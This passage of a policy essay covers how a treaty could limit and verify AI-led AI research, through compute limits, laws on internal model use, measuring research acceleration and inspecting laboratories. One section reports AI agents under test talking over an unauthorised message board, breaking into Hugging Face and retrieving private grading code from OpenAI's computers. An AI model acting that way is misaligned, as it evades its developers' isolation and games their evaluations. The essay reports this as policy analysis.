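If research effort fell to 10 percent of its current level and progress slowed in proportion, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would take 42 years instead of the 4.2 it takes at a threefold yearly rate. Progress would probably slow by less, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, the same fall would take about 13 years at 10 percent of current effort and 42 years at 1 percent.

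Even 13 years would make the compute limits far easier to maintain. But the estimate assumes that the people who stop are as productive as those who continue, and a determined government would try to keep its best researchers working in secret. It also assumes that people do the research. If AI systems could do it, removing 90 percent of the people might reduce the effort by much less than 90 percent.

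## Covering unreleased models and AI that does AI research

Limits on training runs no longer matter once training ends, and product rules start only when a company offers the model to someone else. In between, the company can keep the model and use it internally. Under the MIRI draft, further training would still count towards the limits, but using the model to write code and plan experiments would not, because that is inference. The draft's restrictions on research would apply to some of that work, but inspectors would need to know about it to enforce them.

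This gap matters more now that developers can use unreleased models to do AI research. At two operations per weight in use, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations for each token. Chips usually reach a smaller share of their top speed when generating tokens than in training. At an assumed 10 percent, sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could produce about 21,600 tokens a second, enough to run more than 400 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. DeepSeek-V3 itself would be a poor researcher, but a later model of the same size might not be.

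### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Agents are models that can operate computers and carry out tasks in many steps. OpenAI had given these agents a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, five agents also used the others' work to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code.

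All this happened in a developer's own test. A rule that begins at release governs what a company offers its customers, so it would not have covered the incident even if the public could already use the same models. The incident also complicates the many proposals to make companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, because testing for hacking skill requires running a model capable of hacking, and the test needs its own safeguards.

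California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). A treaty would have to set duties before any harm occurs, rather than punish carelessness afterward as a lawsuit can.

### Laws that already cover internal use

Two existing texts set such duties. The first is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later refinement, and it applies to a developer from the start of training. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, it requires them to:

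- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their own use of a model and from a model that gets round oversight
- explain in that framework how they review the risks before they release a model or use it extensively in-house
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose

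All developers of such models must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

SB 53 is unusual in covering internal use, but it is mainly a disclosure law. Companies write their own safety frameworks, and officials cannot order them to stop using a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements. The summaries that companies submit are exempt from California's public-records law, so they would do little to reassure a foreign government.

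The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers theft of weights or loss of control that causes injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in could qualify only as this kind of deception, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it doesn't.

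The second text is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The chapter on safety and security covers the most powerful models and sets duties at several points:

- Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, the company must have a framework for managing its risks.
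- During development, it must run lighter evaluations at trigger points that it defines, for example by training compute or stage of development.
- Before the model goes on the market, it must complete a full risk assessment and give the Commission a report.
- Throughout, it must protect the weights from theft. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days.

The European duties cover more of a model's development than the Californian ones but, like the duty to notify, apply only if the company plans to put the model on the EU market. The AI Act's preamble says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's own model used purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that designs its successor is a hard case. If the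 successor goes on sale, a regulator could argue that the internal model was essential to the product. If the company keeps the successor for internal use too, that argument fails, so a company has fewer duties when it releases neither model.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Internal use matters most when a model is used to build better models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic said it had not reached this point. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached an earlier milestone, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human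 supervision, by March 2028.

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

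How much the rise in code output overstates the gain in productivity depends on the rest of the job. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled what happens when work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then making coding instantaneous would only double the number of projects they could finish, and so the amount of useful code they could produce. An eightfold rise would mean that AI had also sped up the other half of the work, or that much of the extra code was of little value. For instance, people may test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

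Other measures come closer to research itself. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, its best model made the code run three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 a newer one made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. However, the goal is fixed in advance, and choosing goals is still the part of research AI does worst.

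Anthropic also tried to measure models' judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models propose a next step based on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared each proposal with the human's choice. It rated the proposals of the best model of November 2025 better than the human's choice 51 percent of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 better 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20 percent of the time. Because Anthropic picked the first set for the humans' mistakes, the rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone.

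OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference. Most importantly, people still have to do the parts that the agents cannot, and an average of these figures would hide this.

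### How fast are the models improving?

Another approach is to measure how quickly the models improve, regardless of who does the work. METR did this at Anthropic's invitation between August and October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks working with internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

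The estimate is based on an index that combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about this.

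The result depends a good deal on method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have scored its older models too low, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, while much real research is messier.

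Outsiders could not have made this estimate from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The sustained acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and including them also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Regulators would therefore be late to notice a speed-up if a treaty measured progress by what companies sell.

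*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains in three steps why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If the two contributed equally before, the required factor is 3, and if methods contributed two-thirds, it is 2.5. Cotra allows for 2 to 3.
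2. New methods require both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a factor of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so the help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is that it now has to equal a tenfold speed-up of every researcher.

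Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits surprisingly well. But METR (2026) found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

In a letter to the prime minister dated 29 November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is "highly uncertain" but believes that capabilities could advance faster than people can oversee them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's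 researchers described "signs of life".

### What a treaty limit would need

A treaty could not simply ban AI from helping with AI research, because engineers everywhere use it to write code. Negotiators would need to define the point at which help becomes dangerous, choose a measurement that developers cannot easily distort, give outsiders enough access to apply it, and agree in advance on what happens when someone passes that point.

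#### A definition

Anthropic's safety policy contains the most concrete definition so far. By Cotra's account, the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires overall progress to be running, or about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be the automation of research rather than more compute.

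The definition has already produced disagreement. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that it has already done so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. Rival governments would have more reason to disagree than these parties, which are friendly and looking at much the same data.

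METR's best estimate is 1.9, just under a limit of 2, but the confidence interval runs from well below the limit to well above it. A treaty would therefore have to say who bears the burden of proof, and that choice would matter more than the number set as the limit. Anthropic could continue if the limit applied only when evaluators were 95 percent confident that a developer had exceeded it, but would have to stop if the developer had to show with the same confidence that it was below the limit.

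#### A measure that resists gaming

A company that boasts about AI's contribution today would have an incentive to understate it under a treaty, and could act on that incentive without a large conspiracy. It could have engineers retype or lightly edit code to lower the share attributed to AI. It could also test its internal models less often, or report higher scores for its old models so that the new ones seemed less of an advance.

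In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. The division of compute looks the most useful for a treaty because inspectors could compare it with chip records. If a developer reported that agents used 5 percent of its chips for research but the records showed 40 percent, it would have to explain the difference. But the figure would not measure what the agents achieved, so negotiators would probably also want a measure of results.

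#### Access for outside evaluators

METR's work shows that outsiders can learn a lot in a few weeks. Repeating it at ten companies would take only about 25 people at a time. But Anthropic chose to let METR in and could decide what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers.

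This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. The evidence that would convince China that an American company was complying might also help Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access like that of its own risk staff. Chan and Huamani report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also supports giving evaluators employee-like access. A treaty could use similar evaluators if governments accepted their conclusions without seeing all the evidence. Governments would need to trust the evaluators a great deal, particularly if most came from one country.

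#### An agreed response

Anthropic says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Without such terms, the parties would have to start negotiating after finding that research had doubled in speed, when the leading developer had most to lose. They could instead agree in advance on responses that become stricter as research accelerates. A modest acceleration might require more frequent reports, a larger one a cut in the chips available to research agents, and a still larger one a halt to the agents' work until evaluators had examined the safeguards.

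The response also has to be quick. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 21 weeks. If the pace doubled again, that figure would rise to about 42 weeks. Continuous measurement by resident evaluators would therefore suit a treaty better than occasional studies.

### Keeping research skills out of new models

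An alternative is to prevent models from becoming good at AI research. Scher suggests an agreement might limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a ceiling on tests of AI research. Inspectors would check the data before or during training and test the model afterwards.

Inspectors could check the limit on code by counting, but a percentage restricts large models less than small ones. Five percent of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would be 740 billion tokens of code, whereas OpenAI trained Codex, an early programming model, on 100 billion in 2021. An absolute limit would solve this problem. Negotiators would also need to decide how to count code that a model generates and learns from during post-training, which may improve its skill more than the code in its original data.

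The ceiling on test scores addresses the actual concern more directly but is harder to enforce. Scher concedes that evaluators cannot currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do. They can try to draw out hidden ability by giving the model extra training or better tools, but a low score may still mean they did not try hard enough.

Both limits would be expensive because programming is one of the main uses of AI, and a model that is bad at writing code would be useless to many customers. States could keep existing models for programming and apply the limits only to new ones, but some existing models already do substantial research work. The proposal would have cost less and achieved more a few years ago.

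Scher explains why it may still be worthwhile. As long as research needs human experts, a secret project has to recruit from a fairly small group, some of whom may reveal it. Once a model can do the work, the project needs only chips and a copy of the model's weights. Governments would therefore have to keep capable models from spreading, and Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state. However, governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people.

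### Would a shortage of compute slow the process?

Even thousands of AI systems doing research would need chips for their experiments. If those experiments are the bottleneck, limits on compute would also limit self-improvement, and a treaty might need few rules specific to AI-led research. Scher notes that no public evidence establishes how severe this bottleneck is and that earlier studies disagreed.

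Economists describe the disagreement in terms of how well labour can substitute for experiments. Let L be research labour, E the compute for experiments, and R the speed of research, each equal to 1 at the start. A common formula is R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), in which a higher ρ means that the two are better substitutes. As ρ approaches zero, R becomes the square root of L × E, which is the assumption in Cotra's second step. The results differ enormously:

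| How well labour replaces experiments | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 100 times the labour, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Moderately (ρ near 0) | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Well (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 30 | 27 |

In the first case, unlimited labour could at most double the speed of research, and cutting the compute for experiments by 90 percent would slow it greatly. In the last case, the same cut would hardly slow it. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements, using data from four leading developers. They found that the two were substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that allowed for the growing size of leading-edge experiments.

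METR's assessment is some evidence against the first case. If Cotra is right that methods are improving two to three times as fast because of AI, labour already contributes about as much as the first row allows, or more. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, and no treaty had cut the company's compute.

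Anthropic expects bottlenecks to move. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so review has become a constraint. The company thinks that if AI took over the whole process, the pace would depend on the available compute and how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently. This suggests that compute limits could slow research, but only up to a point, because the systems would be working to improve that efficiency.

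The formula also leaves out that AI researchers themselves run on chips. A treaty that reduced a developer's total compute would reduce both L and E, so it would slow research more than the last column suggests. But the developer could move chips from serving customers to research, which an agreement on total compute would not prevent. A limit on self-improvement should therefore cover how developers use their chips as well as how many they have.

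### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Government and company leaders discussed these dangers with unusual urgency in the autumn of 2026. In a 12 September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

Nine days later, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 initial signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore. They asked companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that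 could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models crossed capability thresholds.

That last request is the most relevant to self-improvement because a capability threshold could apply to an internal model, whereas a requirement to test before deployment would let a company use a model in-house indefinitely. The signatories did not define the thresholds, though, or say that developers should stop when they reached one.

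Brakel (2026), of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, welcomed the Call in *We must pressure AI companies* but wanted more direct action. Brakel urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already made the same demand. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned them not to shield companies from liability in return for the companies accepting inspectors.

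The United States, China and Britain had not signed the Call by 21 September. Chan and Huamani report that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. China has been proposing a global organisation for AI cooperation since July 2025, one that would emphasise shared development and wider access. Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to limit internal use or AI-led research, including in their new dialogue. Most of the leading developers are in these two countries, so an institution without both could set standards but would have few of the relevant models to inspect.

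Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is the next opportunity to bring them together, because both belong to the G20. Its principle of independent checks could cover internal models if negotiators applied it to development, as The Straits Times' account of the proposal suggests. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, two days before he presented the compact, and planned to speak to Altman.

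Only the Californian law and the EU's AI Act, which the code of practice supports, bind anyone before release:

| Measure | Status | Effect on an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law, in effect from January 2026 | Risk framework, regular summaries and incident reports |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary means of complying with a binding law | Assessments and security during development, if the model is headed for the EU market |
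| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Political statement | None, though it seeks tests before deployment |
| US–China dialogue | Talks | None |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal for 2027 | None yet |

Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. If Anthropic kept up the pace that METR estimated, it would make as much progress before the summit as it would have made in almost two years at its earlier pace.

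## Checking compliance and acting on suspicion

The best way to verify a ban on AI research depends on who might break it. Scher, who catalogues 28 verification mechanisms, considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and its own hidden data centre, and other countries might not know about it. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek has great expertise, but it generally obeys the law and inspectors know where to find it. A rogue academic might continue the research out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress unless the work led to a wholly new kind of AI.

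Scher sorts the mechanisms into four groups:

- Eight are for covert projects, including whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, searches and sting operations.
- Twelve are for high-risk organisations, which would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. They include resident auditors, automated code review and registration of research plans.
- Five check what declared chips are doing.
- Three aim to stop people from building or spreading models that can do AI research, or from spreading the secret methods and data that companies already have.

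Five of the 28 would make violations rarer without revealing any. For example, leaders could order officials to report secret projects, much as the CIA's director ordered his staff in 1973 to report activities outside the agency's charter.

Seven mechanisms look the most useful. The ratings for privacy and readiness are rough, because much depends on how governments use each one.

| Mechanism | What it can detect | What it needs | Cost in privacy | Ready? |
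|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and hidden chips | Safe channels, legal protection, asylum | Low | Yes |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret projects that leave traces in messages, payments or hiring | Capable agencies that share some findings | High for the people watched | Yes |
| Interviews | Forbidden work since the ban began | Access to researchers | Moderate | Yes |
| Automated code review | Forbidden research at declared organisations | A reliable AI reviewer and proof that it sees all the code | Low if only violations reach inspectors | No |
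| Resident auditors | Forbidden research at declared organisations | Trained staff and broad access | High, especially for trade secrets | Yes |
| Registration of plans | Mostly accidental violations | Expert reviewers and clear rules | Moderate, since plans contain unpublished ideas | Partly |
| Review of training code | New methods that someone tries to use on declared chips | All the code, and a list of known methods | High if people read the code | Partly |

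### People who know about a secret project

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. The MIRI draft would protect employees, suppliers, officials and others who report a violation in good faith. It would void any contract that forbids them to speak, and parties would offer them and their families asylum or other protection. Governments could also offer money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That model suits companies better than states, because a government may never pay a fine for a secret project. Scher and colleagues add that governments may see such rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

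The chance of a leak depends heavily on the size of the project. If each member has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an 87 percent chance of exposure within a year, one with 50 has a 39 percent chance, and one with ten has a 10 percent chance. The 1 percent figure is invented and may be far too high for a police state. Biopreparat, despite its size, operated for about 16 years before its first important defector reached the West. A treaty could help most by making it safer for members to report a project.

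The MIRI draft gives the treaty's agency two conflicting duties. The agency must protect informants' identities, but it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese project, the agency might therefore send the report to Beijing. Negotiators would have to exempt informants' names, and probably any other identifying details, from the duty to share.

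Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without anyone's cooperation. They can intercept messages, recruit informants and track spending on chips and salaries. They can also read what researchers publish, as the IAEA does with nuclear science, though this works best when researchers aren't hiding their work. All of this happens already, and a treaty would add a promise not to interfere with other countries' satellites and similar means of monitoring. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, partly because it needs relatively few chips.

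Intelligence can also be wrong. Scher compares the search for unknown projects to intelligence work on weapons of mass destruction, citing a 2004 British review of that work. The review found serious flaws in the sources behind the case against Iraq, which had no stockpiles of such weapons when the United States and Britain invaded.

Interviews are cheaper and less secretive. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may already question staff at the sites they visit. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields. The researcher's own government could observe to prevent misconduct, but its presence might keep her from speaking freely, particularly if that government runs the secret project. The draft would let the agency monitor where such people work, and the version on the website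 If Anyone Builds It would also let it track their whereabouts. This would be a heavy burden on someone whose only connection with restricted research is an old job.

### How many people would need watching?

Scher and colleagues arrive at their figure of about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies by counting names. Papers and announcements for six well-known models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, list 2,708 contributors in all. They roughly double this to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little to count. The wider estimates grow quickly:

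| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

Interviewing tens of thousands of people is possible but expensive. If a team of two could prepare and conduct 200 interviews a year, 25 teams could interview 5,000 people annually, and 350 teams could interview 70,000. The teams could leave out most of the chip companies' employees, because a few rogue engineers could not build a chip factory by themselves.

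#### An illustration: most of the people flagged are innocent

Suppose 70 of the 70,000 conference attendees are secretly doing forbidden research. Suppose also that a screening method, perhaps combining interviews and financial records, flags 90 percent of violators and only 1 percent of innocent people. These figures are invented, and they assume the method is more accurate than it would likely be.

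The method catches 63 of the 70 violators. It also flags 699 of the 69,930 innocent people. About 8 percent of the 762 people flagged are violators.

A second test can help a lot. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it leaves 57 violators and seven innocent people under suspicion, so almost nine in ten suspects are guilty. But the two tests together miss 13 violators. They may also make the same mistakes, since an interviewer and software that examines a researcher's computer could both flag her for working odd hours on a private project.

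Another solution is to screen fewer people. If 50 of the 70 violators worked among the 5,000 staff at leading companies, one round of screening there would flag 45 violators and about 50 innocent people. That is a much better ratio, but the screening would not cover the other 20 violators.

Scher also proposes research into lie detection, while noting that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests whose reliability science has not established. Even a weak signal could help investigators decide where to look next. Using it this way is reasonable only if a bad result leads to further questions and never, by itself, to punishment. Repeated screening increases the risk of wrongly flagging someone. If the agency screened everyone once a year for ten years and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag nearly one in ten innocent people at least once.

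### Inside the known laboratories

Intelligence agencies may see too little, but inspectors of a known company can see too much, including secrets unrelated to compliance. The most promising answer is automated code review, in which an AI system would scan all the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations to human inspectors. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws.

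An AI reviewer is not ready for use in a treaty, however. Outsiders would need to know that the system had reviewed everything, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not sabotaging the review. It would also have to judge whether a method was both new and important, which experts disagree about. The company would want proof that the reviewer didn't leak its secrets, and the two governments might not trust the same AI.

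Human auditors could start sooner. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read, but not change, messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Many companies already keep detailed logs of experiments and record employees' screens, so the inspectors could use existing systems.

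The obvious objection is that Chinese inspectors would learn American companies' methods, and vice versa. The commentary replies that states can already steal most of these secrets through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs. It also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases.

Neither reply is fully convincing. An inspector who reads a training log may learn how to train the model, which is a risk that counting warheads doesn't carry. Theft is also slower and less complete than access granted to inspectors. Anthropic would not let even METR, a friendly evaluator, publish most of its most informative evidence. Still, the proposal shows that lack of consent, more than lack of technology, stands in the way of inspecting known companies. Two governments that had agreed to stop developing better models might also worry less about revealing how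 they built the old ones.

IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

At least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no restricted research was under way, much as American chief executives must personally certify their companies' accounts. This would place little burden on the company, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent violator. A much stricter option is to have researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices, on computers that record their activity. Intelligence agencies and some companies already impose such conditions, but foreign oversight of the recordings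 would be new.

Registering research plans falls between these extremes. It prevents honest mistakes and gives auditors something to compare with the work they observe. If a company registers a project on medical images but its researchers spend their time on language models, the auditor can ask why. The plans would be valuable to a competitor, so the agency would have to guard them as carefully as code.

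### Unfamiliar methods on declared chips

Researchers on a secret project may eventually want more compute than they can hide. They could develop a method on a small cluster and then try to use it on a large, declared one. Inspectors could catch them there by reviewing the training code for methods nobody had seen before. Scher considers this code review especially valuable because, under most plausible treaties, all the largest data centres would be declared.

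Inspectors need a list of existing methods to recognise a new one. Leading companies have many unpublished methods, so they would have to disclose these when the treaty began or risk being accused later of breaking it. A company might also claim it had discovered a suspicious method before the ban. One solution is for companies to deposit sealed, dated copies of their code, which inspectors would open only in a dispute. Scher mentions a similar idea, a cryptographically signed record of a company's software for later audit.

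Finding an unfamiliar method would also not prove that anyone had broken the rules, since an honest engineer could have discovered it by accident. It would justify asking where the method came from, which the notes and experiments behind it should show.

Tests of finished models can also help detect violations. If a treaty has stopped both large training runs and research, new models should hardly improve, so a sudden improvement suggests a violation. But evaluators need access to a model to test it, so they can't catch one that is kept wholly secret. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and nobody can predict precisely how much ability a given amount of compute and data should produce.

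### Hidden data centres

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A project could use one to test ideas and to run AI systems that do the research, and every method that relies on declared chips would miss it.

Large sites are difficult to hide. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, gives this as a main reason for monitoring compute instead of data or algorithms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) list several ways to find hidden sites: satellite images (including infrared ones that show heat), records from the suppliers of specialised equipment, news and social media, and inspections of suspicious sites. They warn that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to find with these methods.

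A bigger cluster is easier to find and finishes the same computation sooner. The next table assumes, as before, that each H100 runs at 40 percent of its top speed. The dates come from the timetable in an appendix to the MIRI draft.

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power for the chips alone | Can satellites help? | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 70 megawatts | Yes | Day 1 |
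| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 megawatts | Yes | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 700 kilowatts | Somewhat | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 70 kilowatts | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 11 kilowatts | No | Year 2 |

The timetable conflicts with the draft's own 120-day deadline for registering every group above 16 chips, and is probably more realistic. Below about 1,000 chips, the search depends mainly on sales records, informants and the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Most are presumably scattered among ordinary businesses, but a government could try to collect them.

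There is less public evidence than the satellite column suggests. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI, which maps these sites from images and documents, as saying that sites below 100 megawatts are less likely to be reported. By the figures above, a site with 100,000 H100s could be that small. Epoch AI adds that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, but they too have to tell an undeclared AI site from thousands of ordinary data centres.

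#### Is 98.5 percent enough?

Some researchers are more optimistic. The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, proposes in Plan A that the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres open to each other's auditors. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

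The remaining 1.5 percent still matters, because it amounts to 150,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 million in the world. If one government held all 150,000 and could use them together, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in under five hours and 10^26 in about 19 days. More probably, many owners would each hold a small share. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

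The comparison with open projects also matters less under the MIRI draft. Declared projects continue under Plan A, so a covert project has to catch up with them as they advance, whereas under a halt even a slow covert project eventually passes them. A halt therefore needs either a more thorough search for hidden chips or a way to stop their owners from making progress.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. One of its schemes requires special hardware in the data centres, so it works only where their locations are known.

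#### When AI does the research

Automated research makes hidden data centres more dangerous because fewer people need to know about them. If ten people and thousands of AI agents could do the work of 200 researchers, the yearly chance of a leak in the earlier example would fall from 87 percent to 10 percent. Lists of researchers would become less useful for the same reason.

Software on declared chips could scan every request to a model and every answer for forbidden research. Companies already screen their models' use this way for other dangers. But it would be hard to prove to a foreign government that the screening covers everything, and it would not detect a stolen or downloaded model running on hidden chips. That is a strong argument for agreeing on a treaty before such models are common. Scher thinks AI will probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time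 any agreement takes effect.

### From suspicion to response

The MIRI draft sets out what should happen when someone suspects a violation. Suppose a former technician tells the Japanese government about 2,000 undeclared AI chips in an American warehouse. At the speed assumed above, the chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

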